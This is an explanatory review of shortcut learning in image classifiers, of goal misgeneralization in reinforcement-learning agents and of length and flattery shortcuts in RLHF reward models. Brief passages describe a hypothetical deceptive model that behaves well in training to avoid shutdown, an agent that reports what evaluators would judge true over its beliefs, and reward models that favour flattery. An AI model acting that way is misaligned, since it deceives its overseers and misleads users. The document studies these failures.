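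The same study found that heart monitor wires were a previously unreported shortcut for detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The researchers grouped similar X-rays and compared the groups on which the network did best and worst. Among patients without atelectasis, 95% of the sampled X-rays in the worst group showed the wires, against 10% in the best group. Among patients with atelectasis the pattern reversed, with wires in 50% of the worst group and 99% of the best. Because the groups were hand-picked, these figures can't give the overall rate of counterexamples, but they show that some patients without atelectasis had wires and some patients with it did not. All of these studies used research models that no hospital relied on.

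### Hospital markers in pneumonia X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, simulated a pneumonia screening programme with X-rays from several hospitals. Pneumonia labels were on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. Ranking the X-rays only by the pneumonia rate at their source gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data.

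A network trained on both archives scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone, 0.733 on those from the NIH alone and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It could evidently tell the hospitals apart, and a separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to do so correctly identified more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each. Heat maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right, but most other parts of the image were also enough to identify the hospital.

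If the shortcut is the rule "Mount Sinai means pneumonia", its counterexamples are the 27,881 Mount Sinai X-rays without pneumonia and the 1,353 NIH X-rays with it. Together they make up 19% of the two archives, nearly four times the rate in Waterbirds. The rule works poorly as a yes-or-no answer, but the probability of pneumonia is about 1% for an NIH X-ray and 34% for a Mount Sinai one, so a network that outputs probabilities gains a lot from identifying the hospital.

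This also means that most of a first model's mistakes would not be counterexamples. A model that used only the hospital would never give pneumonia a probability above one half, so it would misclassify all 15,868 pneumonia cases. Only the 1,353 cases from the NIH are counterexamples.

Zech and colleagues then built training cohorts with 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied how the pneumonia cases were divided between them.

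| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As pneumonia cases were divided more unevenly between the NIH and Mount Sinai, the network did better on test data from those two hospitals and worse on data from Indiana. In the first row, only about 10 of the 1,000 pneumonia cases come from the NIH. Yet counterexamples still make up 45% of that cohort, because about 9,000 Mount Sinai patients have no pneumonia. The overall counterexample rate is therefore a poor guide for a rare diagnosis, and it is better to count counterexamples separately in each class.

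Training on a single hospital might not have avoided the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly separate portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). The researchers realised only after looking through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

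### How merged datasets remove the counterexamples

When two archives are merged, their rates of disease determine how many counterexamples there are. Suppose a share $w_A$ of the data comes from archive A and a share $w_B$ from archive B, and a share $p_A$ or $p_B$ of each archive has the disease. The counterexample rate for the rule "archive A means disease" is

$$\alpha = w_A(1-p_A)+w_B\,p_B$$

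For Mount Sinai and the NIH, this gives the 19% above. If every patient in archive A has the disease and no patient in archive B does, α is zero. Any property that differs consistently between the archives, such as marker style or how the scanner processes images, then predicts the diagnosis perfectly.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, there were few X-rays of infected patients, so several groups built training sets by combining a small collection of positive cases with a large older archive of negative ones. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this approach with 408 positive X-rays gathered from publications and websites and negative X-rays from ChestX-ray14. The networks did well on held-out X-rays from the same mixture but lost half of their performance on X-rays from Spain.

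Heat maps highlighted left-right markers, image edges and the position of the shoulders, and the researchers checked some of these by editing the X-rays. When they swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, the odds of COVID-19 that the network assigned to the uninfected patient rose about a million-fold.

A picture's source was perfectly correlated with its diagnosis, but some individual cues were not. Arrows and other annotations appeared only in the positive collection, and presumably not on every picture there. A network can combine many such partial cues to guess the source almost perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a popular family of remedies, which trains a network to ignore a picture's source, can't work here because the network would also have to ignore the diagnosis.

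The researchers had expected better results from a second dataset, in which positives and negatives both came from the Valencia region. Networks trained on it also did much worse on outside data. Similar geography was not enough to prevent this because the two archives still covered different periods and one covered more hospitals than the other.

Other papers on COVID-19 X-rays report similar results. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.96 on data from the training source and 0.63 on data from an unseen source, and suggests that earlier models may have used the patients' age. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast alone distinguished positives from negatives in COVIDx, a dataset compiled by computer scientists. It found neither shortcut in three datasets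 curated by medical professionals. This supports careful curation, though the test covered only those two properties.

It is unclear how much any of these models were used to diagnose patients. Allen School (2021), the computer science school where DeGrave and colleagues worked, reported evidence that several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, partly because doctors diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test. A review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason for this lack.

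### Skin lesions, horses and huskies

A training set can also have plenty of counterexamples in one class and none in the other. *Interpretations Are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) studied a public archive of skin lesion images in which about half of the benign lesions, and none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby. The benign lesions without patches contradict the rule "no patch means malignant". But no image contradicts "a patch means benign", so a network can use the patch to recognise half of the benign lesions and use the skin only in the other images. A melanoma with a patch would be the first conflict case it is given. The example in *What is Missing?*, where every benign training image had a patch, is the complete version of the same problem.

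Narla and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, reported that their algorithm was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them. Doctors sometimes measure harmless moles too, so this correlation was presumably imperfect.

The horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, a benchmark from 2007, resemble the coloured patches. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) used heat maps to show that one classifier recognised many horses by a line of text in the corner, the source tag of a horse-photo archive. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. Removing it stopped the classifier from labelling the picture as a horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a car made the classifier label that picture as a horse. Untagged horses were common in the training data, but a tagged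 picture without a horse would have been very unlikely. The test pictures had the same tags, so accuracy on them did not reveal the problem.

A frequently cited classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow was given this flaw on purpose, so it does not count as a discovered shortcut. In a 2016 paper, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained it on 20 hand-picked pictures in which every wolf was in snow and no husky was, to test whether explanations would help people notice the flaw. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues cite that paper when they mention a system of this kind as an example of a mistake no human would make. The experiment shows that a network can learn such a rule, but it is not evidence of how often this happens by accident.

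### The 2018 Uber crash

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in autonomous mode struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In a Fortune article about Aligned AI, *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, Kahn (2023) presents the crash as a case of complete correlation. According to the article, Uber's training data showed pedestrians only in crosswalks, so the software learned to identify crosswalks instead of people. Kahn gives no source for this.

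The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and found a different failure. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each switch discarded the record of her earlier movement, so the system kept predicting that she was standing still or travelling along the next lane. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, delayed braking for one second to guard against false alarms. The safety operator was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show.

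The system was designed to assign likely goals to the objects it recognised, but it assigned none to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Streetsblog (2019) and Fortune (2019) quote the investigators' finding that the design did not include "a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". But the NTSB also explains that if the system kept classifying someone as a pedestrian, it could use their observed speed to predict that they would cross away from a crosswalk. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the software could detect pedestrians only at crosswalks. Having too few pedestrians away from crosswalks in the training data might have contributed to the misclassification, but this is a guess, and the crash is not a documented case of complete correlation.

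### The cases compared

| Counterexamples in the training data | Case and shortcut | How it came to light | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Pneumothorax: chest drain | A radiologist reviewed the errors | Studied only |
| Common, rate unknown | Atelectasis: heart-monitor wires | Researchers compared the best and worst groups | Studied only |
| Common (19%) | Pneumonia: hospital | Test at another hospital | Simulated screening |
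| Rare among pneumonia cases (1%) | Pneumonia: hospital, most uneven cohorts | Built as an experiment | Studied only |
| Absent for malignant lesions | Skin lesions: coloured patch | Visible in the archive | Studied only |
| Probably absent for pictures without horses | Horses: source tag | Heat maps | Research benchmark |
| Absent | COVID-19: source of the X-ray | Test at other hospitals, heat maps | One similar model in hospitals, purpose unclear |
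| Absent | Wolves and huskies: snow | Built on purpose | Demonstration |
| Unknown | Uber: crosswalks (unconfirmed) | Fatal crash | Tested on public roads |

The only entry with rare counterexamples is an experiment. Such cases may well exist in practice but are hard to notice.

### Failures that averages hide

On most benchmarks, the models that do best on data from the training source also do best on data from a new source. Researchers have often taken this as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare, but Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the pattern can come from averaging over very different images.

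Suppose the new data contain 800 pictures that fit the shortcut and 200 that conflict with it. Model A relies heavily on the shortcut and correctly classifies 98% of the fitting pictures and 60% of the conflicting ones, for an overall accuracy of 90.4%. Model B relies on it less and gets 94% and 75%, or 90.2% overall. Model A is more accurate on average, both here and on the training source, but 15 points less accurate on the conflicting pictures.

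Their method, OODSelect, searches for the pictures on which the usual pattern reverses. It gives each new picture $j$ a selection value $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and minimises

$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{source}},\ \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(s)\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

The first term is the correlation, across models, between accuracy on the training source and accuracy on the selected pictures. The second keeps the number of selected pictures close to a chosen size $S$. The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and checked each selection on models not used to make it.

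For chest X-rays, models were trained on four archives and tested on a fifth. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 across all 71,433 new X-rays, but −0.60 on a selection of 55,000 of them. The size of the largest selection with a correlation below −0.3 varied by dataset, from 6% of a set of sketches to half of a set of online comments and about three quarters of the X-rays. In wildlife photographs, the method tended to select half-hidden or infrared animals and leave out well-lit ones in the middle of the frame.

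Hard pictures don't explain the reversal, because the correlation was near zero on the pictures that most models got wrong. Random selections showed the usual positive correlation. The reversal was somewhat weaker but still present when the models used for selecting and for checking had different architectures.

The figure of three quarters is not the share of patients for whom a shortcut fails. A selection can contain many X-rays that every model classifies correctly, because each one raises every model's accuracy by the same amount and barely affects the correlation. A correlation of −0.6 across models is a tendency and doesn't require the best average model to come last, although MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes one of the researchers as saying that this model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data".

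A reversal also doesn't prove that there is a shortcut, because hospitals label X-rays by different conventions. Zech and colleagues' labels for Mount Sinai, for instance, counted pneumonias that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. The better a model learns the training hospitals' convention, the more often its predictions would differ from the labels of a hospital that uses another one. Salaudeen and colleagues rule out random label noise as an explanation, but a systematic difference in labeling could also produce a reversal. The X-rays they selected did differ from the rest in the patients' sex and race and in the presence of medical devices, which is at least consistent with shortcuts like the chest drain.

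The pattern did not appear in models that match images with text and had no training on these tasks. Their correlations stayed between 0.62 and 1.00. The researchers advise against reading this as robustness, since both sets of pictures may have been equally new, or equally familiar, to those models. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) supports this caution. It tested general and medical models that process both images and text, and found that models with good average accuracy failed badly on particular diagnoses. To rule out different mixes of patients as the cause, it gave every demographic group the same combination of diagnoses and labels. It does not identify the feature that caused the failures.

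### Which shortcuts people notice

In most of the accidental cases, people noticed the shortcut because they came across a conflict case. The radiologist saw pneumothoraces without drains, and the pneumonia and COVID-19 networks were tested on patients from other hospitals. The table is therefore a biased sample of the shortcuts that exist.

The bias is strongest where conflict cases are rarest. If half of the pneumothoraces have no drain, anyone who reviews a few dozen will see some, but someone who reviews 1,000 pictures will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000. When the correlation is complete in the training data and nearly complete in use, a shortcut can go unnoticed for years. Public data is also overrepresented in the list. Much of what we know about medical shortcuts comes from research on one public dataset, ChestX-ray14, while few outsiders can inspect the training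 data of a commercial product.

Testing at another hospital reduces the bias without removing it, because some shortcuts work there too. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well in new hospitals as in familiar ones. If infection rates differ between men and women everywhere, a model that uses sex will also do well at the new hospital. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease, even though half of it remained when the networks were tested in Spain.

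Audits also tend to be limited to recorded attributes. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that the standard medical audit divides patients by attributes such as sex, and so misses failures that depend on unrecorded properties of the image signal. Automatic searches don't need recorded attributes, but their results can be hard to interpret. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* ran SpRAy, a search method that groups heat maps, on a dataset with a known shortcut. The groups matched that shortcut so poorly that the study suggests SpRAy may have picked up a different one. The study did not investigate what it was.

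## Goal misgeneralization with and without counterexamples in training

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a proxy goal that matched the true goal in training and no longer does. This can happen in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An X-ray classifier that relies on a shortcut only gives a wrong answer, whereas an agent takes many actions and can use its skill to reach the wrong goal.

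The best-known example of goal misgeneralization uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the monsters but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains the idea with the same experiment.

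Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and a trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of situations and actions that results. The policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new situations is low and, on average over its trajectories,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

Here $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of the trajectory if the policy is aiming for one of many possible goals, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ is its probability under a mixture of policies that have no goal. In a small gridworld, a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a policy that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes intractable as the environment grows.

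*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to any learning system. It adds the condition that the model could pursue the intended goal in the new situation after a little tuning, which excludes failures caused by a lack of ability. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

### Distinguishing levels

To ask whether training contained counterexamples, we need to know what a counterexample is for an agent. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, supply a definition. A level $\theta$ is one fully specified situation, such as a maze with its walls, starting point and piece of cheese. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in that level under the true goal $R$, with later rewards counting slightly less,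 and let $\tilde R$ be the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns a true reward more than $C$ below the maximum. With $C=0$, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing.

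Suppose a mouse's intended goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner. If the cheese is in that corner, the same shortest route achieves both goals, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse can achieve the proxy goal perfectly by sitting in the corner until time runs out, without ever reaching the cheese, so the level is distinguishing. But if walls block every route to the cheese, every policy gets zero reward, and the mouse can't learn anything about the intended goal from that level.

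A distinguishing level with the right reward is a counterexample in training, like a correctly labelled waterbird on land in Waterbirds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write $\alpha$ for the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ for their share in deployment. The worrying case is when $\alpha$ is near 0 and $\beta$ is near 1.

### The published examples

The first four rows of the table are from Langosco and colleagues, and the others are from Shah and colleagues.

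| Example | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reach the coin | Reach the right-hand end | None |
| Maze with cheese | Reach the cheese | Reach the upper right corner | None in the main version |
| Maze with coloured shapes | Reach the line | Reach the yellow object | None |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys, open some chests | Almost none (disputable) |
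| Monster Gridworld | Collect apples, avoid monsters | Collect apples and shields | Few (disputable) |
| Tree Gridworld | Chop trees sustainably | Chop as fast as possible | Few until the failure creates them |
| Arithmetic with Gopher | Ask only for unknown values | Always ask at least one question | None among the examples (disputable) |
| Cultural transmission | Visit spheres in the right order | Follow the partner | None |
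| InstructGPT | Be helpful, truthful and harmless | Be informative | Unknown |
| Flight booking | Cheap daytime flights without stops | Expensive night flights without stops | None |
| Image classifiers | For example, detect pneumonia | For example, detect the hospital | Varies |

In the maze with coloured shapes, the agent trained on a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) re-examines this experiment and notes that the choice is a mistake only if the designer meant the line rather than any yellow object.

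Keys and chests is harder to classify. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, test levels had the reverse, and only opening a chest earned reward. In testing, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues set this environment apart from their other three, in which the proxy matched the true goal perfectly. An agent that collected keys and never opened a chest would earn nothing in training, so every training level with a reachable key and chest is a counterexample to the simplest proxy, collecting keys alone. An agent can still learn a mixed goal of collecting keys and opening chests, because gathering keys first takes only a little extra time when keys are scarce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels approximately non-distinguishing, but with $C=0$ many of them would count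 as distinguishing.

In Monster Gridworld, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one for colliding with a monster, and a shield destroys one monster. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were worth having. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. They point out that training contained the information needed to tell the goals apart, since the agent ate some apples and never earned anything for a shield. However, the penalty for overvaluing shields was very small. An agent trained on 100-step episodes encountered periods without monsters and behaved correctly.

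In Tree Gridworld, the agent never stops learning, and trees grow back faster when more of them are left. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always increased its reward. Once it became competent, it usually cleared the whole forest, and it learned to leave trees standing only after a long period with almost no reward. The failure itself gave the agent experience of faster chopping leading to less reward. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and the agent had no further experience to learn from.

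The two language-model examples are the most disputable. Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, had ten sample dialogues in its prompt, each about an expression with exactly two unknown values. When the researchers gave it $6+2$, it asked for the value of 6. All ten dialogues are consistent with both "ask for what is unknown" and "ask at least once". However, the prompt also included an explanation that the computer gives the answer when all values are known, and Gopher's pretraining text presumably contained many ordinary sums.

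InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned on human preferences, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning included few harmful questions, so informative answers were nearly always the right ones. But the people who compared answers were told to put helpfulness first and may have preferred such advice. If so, the reward would be wrong, and this would not be goal misgeneralization. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that these ratings were noisy, and Shah and colleagues leave the question open.

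The cultural transmission agent trained with a partner that always visited a set of coloured spheres in the right order. The partner sometimes dropped out, which taught the agent to remember the order. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that used a wrong order, the agent kept following the new partner and did far worse than random movement, although it could observe its own negative rewards. In the flight-booking example, every flight that Alice turned down had a stop. Her dislike of stops explains all her choices, but an assistant could equally conclude that she likes high prices and night flights.

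Shah and colleagues also count image classifiers as cases of goal misgeneralization, including the pneumonia network, which had many counterexamples in training, and the wolf classifier, which had none. The term therefore covers both imperfect and complete correlation. Most of the clear agent examples had no distinguishing levels, but this is weak evidence of how common such cases are, because the researchers designed most of the examples to fail. Shah and colleagues also describe a hypothetical deceptive model that behaves exactly as intended during training because it expects to be shut down otherwise. This case has no counterexamples by construction, since the model's training behaviour is identical to that of the model its designers wanted.

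### When ordinary training can keep the proxy

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward over the training levels, much as ERM minimises the average loss. In practice, training only gets close to the maximum, so let $\varepsilon$ be the allowed shortfall, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum in training is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best true reward there.

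The proof constructs such a policy:

1. Let the policy pursue the proxy in every level. In distinguishing levels, choose a version that loses more than $C$.
2. In the non-distinguishing training levels, it earns the full true reward.
3. In the other training levels it loses at most 1, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance.
4. In deployment it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of the levels, or more than $\beta C$ on average.

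If $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 1%, $\beta$ is 90% and $C$ is 0.5, the loss from following the proxy is at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 in deployment.

The theorem shows that training may accept the proxy, but not that training will find it. Its condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the proxy loses only half of the reward in distinguishing levels, its average loss is $\alpha/2$, which is within the tolerance up to $\alpha=2\varepsilon$. However, if $\alpha C$ is at least $\varepsilon$, training can't accept a policy that loses more than $C$ in every distinguishing level. At $\alpha=0$ the condition holds even for $\varepsilon=0$, so perfect optimisation would not remove the proxy. The proxy then ties with the intended policy on training reward, just as the background rule tied with the bird rule on training labels.

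### Minimising the worst regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a different objective, based on regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible result in a level:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

An adversary, in practice another algorithm, chooses the mix of levels $\Lambda$ on which the policy's average regret is highest, and training looks for the policy that does best against it:

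$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is reachable and away from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing such levels until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

By Theorem 2, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best true reward in deployment, regardless of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The policy can observe which level it is in, so a single policy could be optimal in all of them, with a worst regret of zero. A policy whose worst regret is within $\varepsilon$ of zero therefore has regret at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels, including the deployment mix.

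The guarantee holds only if the adversary can choose any level that might occur in deployment. If the adversary misses the worst case by up to $\eta$, the bound weakens to $\varepsilon+\eta$. It can weaken further when the agent can't fully observe its level, because two levels that look the same may require different actions.

Training with an adversary that looks for levels with low reward, instead of high regret, does not work. In the mazes, under most training mixes, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the levels this adversary collected, and the agents performed badly everywhere. An impossible level has zero regret, so an adversary that maximises regret does not favour it.

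### How rare is too rare

To test the theorems, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small gridworlds. The first is the maze with cheese in the corner, and the second is a version of keys and chests. In the third, the cheese shares a square with a dish in ordinary training levels, and reaching the dish is the proxy. They varied $\alpha$ from 0.001% to 10%, and also tested 0% and 100%.

| Environment | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
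|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% |
| Keys and chests | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% |
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | 2%, the smallest share tested above zero |

In CoinRun, 2% of levels with randomly placed coins greatly reduced the failure, and more helped further.

These percentages depend on the set-up. In the dish experiment, the researchers encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's only once, to make the dish more prominent. When they encoded both once, ordinary training was fairly robust even at very low values of $\alpha$. Longer training also helped somewhat. At an $\alpha$ of 0.1%, the agent gradually stopped pursuing the dish when training continued past the usual 200 million steps, but at lower values even 1.5 billion steps were not enough.

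At 128 steps per level, 200 million steps amount to about 1.6 million levels, so an $\alpha$ of 1% means roughly 16,000 distinguishing levels, in which the cheese is away from the corner. After ordinary training, the agent in that maze still pursued the proxy. As with coloured digits, both the share of counterexamples and their number matter.

The value of $\alpha$ also depends on which proxy we consider. Langosco and colleagues also placed the cheese at random in a region around the upper right corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. If the region has four open squares, the cheese is away from the exact corner in three quarters of the levels. This is overwhelming evidence against "go to the corner" but very little against "go to that part of the maze and look around". CoinRun also has several candidate proxies, including "go right" and "go to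 the wall", which training never separated. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, it continued to the right all 114 times it got there, but the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest values just before the wall.

An agent can follow the proxy for a while even when many training levels distinguish it from the goal. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) put the cheese in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere in the maze in the rest. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply while a measure of the policy's complexity rose. This resembles the switch from a short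 rule to a longer one in the description-length account of shortcuts.

### Selecting levels by regret

Finding the exact worst mix of levels is impractical, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two existing approximations. PLR⊥ keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels on which the current policy seems to have high regret and trains on those. ACCEL also edits the levels in the buffer, adding or removing walls and moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, its edits never moved the cheese.

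With one exception, both methods trained on distinguishing levels more often than they appeared in the original mix. At an $\alpha$ of 1%, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal in the corner maze, where ordinary training failed. The strongest version, ACCEL with exact values for the best possible reward, was robust in all three environments at every $\alpha$ tested above zero. The lowest of these rates gives about 16 distinguishing levels among the 1.6 million generated for the corner maze.

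JTT also gives failures more weight, but it repeats the same pictures from a fixed error set. The regret buffer changes as the policy learns, and ACCEL fills it with variants of a rare level, which are harder to memorise than copies. Regret also discounts failures that no policy could avoid, so an impossible maze soon leaves the buffer, whereas a mislabelled picture stays in JTT's error set.

The drawback is that calculating regret requires an estimate of the best possible reward in each level, and this caused the one exception. In keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used the highest reward seen so far as its estimate. If an agent could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one, its estimated regret is zero, so ACCEL drops the level as if the agent had mastered it. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*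 (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new estimate that identifies difficult levels better than existing estimates do, especially in large environments. It is meant to improve performance on new levels in general, and testing it on proxy goals would be a natural next step.

### When no level separates the goals

At $\alpha=0$, PLR⊥ and the main version of ACCEL both learned the proxy. Neither could produce a level with the cheese away from the corner, so selection had no such levels to amplify.

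The learned goal then depends on the network and its training history. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, and then offered them pairs of other objects. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with their yellow line. Agents retrained on a second object still favoured features of the first. The preferences were fairly orderly, since a single score per object predicted the more popular one in about 90% of held-out pairs. A simple model of the training process, fitted only to agents trained once, also predicted the preferences of retrained agents. Developers might therefore be able to forecast which proxy an agent will learn, but the evidence so far comes from one kind of network in small mazes, with one training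 run per agent.

Earlier training may also explain why a language model agent behaved similarly to the agent in the keys-and-chests example. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that the agent reliably used a key when a door blocked its way, but that keys with no purpose also influenced its route. The paper conjectures that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

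A developer who can make new levels can fix the problem more directly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese to a random place, or change the numbers of keys and chests. It filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and restored correct behaviour even when the original training mix had no such levels. Shah and colleagues got a similar result in CoinRun without an adversary. When they placed the coin at random within the last fifth of the level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere. Neither remedy required anyone to know the proxy in advance, but someone had to decide to vary the position of the cheese or coin. Shah and colleagues consider this the core difficulty, since real training has many fixed features that nobody thinks to vary, such as the absence of a pandemic.

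Another approach is to continue training on new levels without reward information. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent first trained on levels with the coin always on the right, then on levels with the coin elsewhere and no reward information. The paper reports that the agent generalised to the correct goal. Such levels can reveal that two goals differ, as unlabelled pictures do for DivDis, but not which goal the designers meant.

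The edited levels did show this, because they came with a reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward favours the true goal in distinguishing levels. This is easy to arrange in a gridworld, where the program can reward the agent for reaching the cheese wherever it is. If the reward were wrong in exactly those levels, the adversary would select the ones where the agent earned too little of the wrong reward, and training would reinforce the mistake.

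For some pairs of goals, no correctly rewarded training example can distinguish one from the other. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) compare an honest agent, which reports what it believes, with one that gives the answer its evaluators would judge true. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee the honest agent, even if all the feedback in training is correct. To separate the two agents, a developer would need a question that the evaluators get wrong, and on that question their feedback would reward the second agent.

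## Length, style and flattery in human preference data

Language models get much of their training feedback from people who compare answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person reads a prompt and two possible answers and picks one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a network that scores an answer to a given prompt. They then train the language model to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way.

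Preference data record which answer people chose, but not why. If the chosen answers tend to be longer, use more lists or agree more with the user, a reward model can predict the choices better by rewarding those features. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* treats long-windedness, an agreeable tone and flattery as shortcuts of this kind.

### The reward model as a classifier

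Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, describe the standard training objective, which uses the Bradley–Terry formula. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the first answer scores 1 point higher than the second, there is a 73% chance that people prefer it, and if it scores 3 points higher, the chance is 95%. Training minimises cross-entropy, as for an image classifier, but the input is a pair of answers and the label is the person's choice.

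Only differences between the two answers in a pair matter, so the length shortcut is the rule "choose the longer answer". A conflict case is a pair in which the longer answer is worse, and it is a counterexample if the person chose the shorter one.

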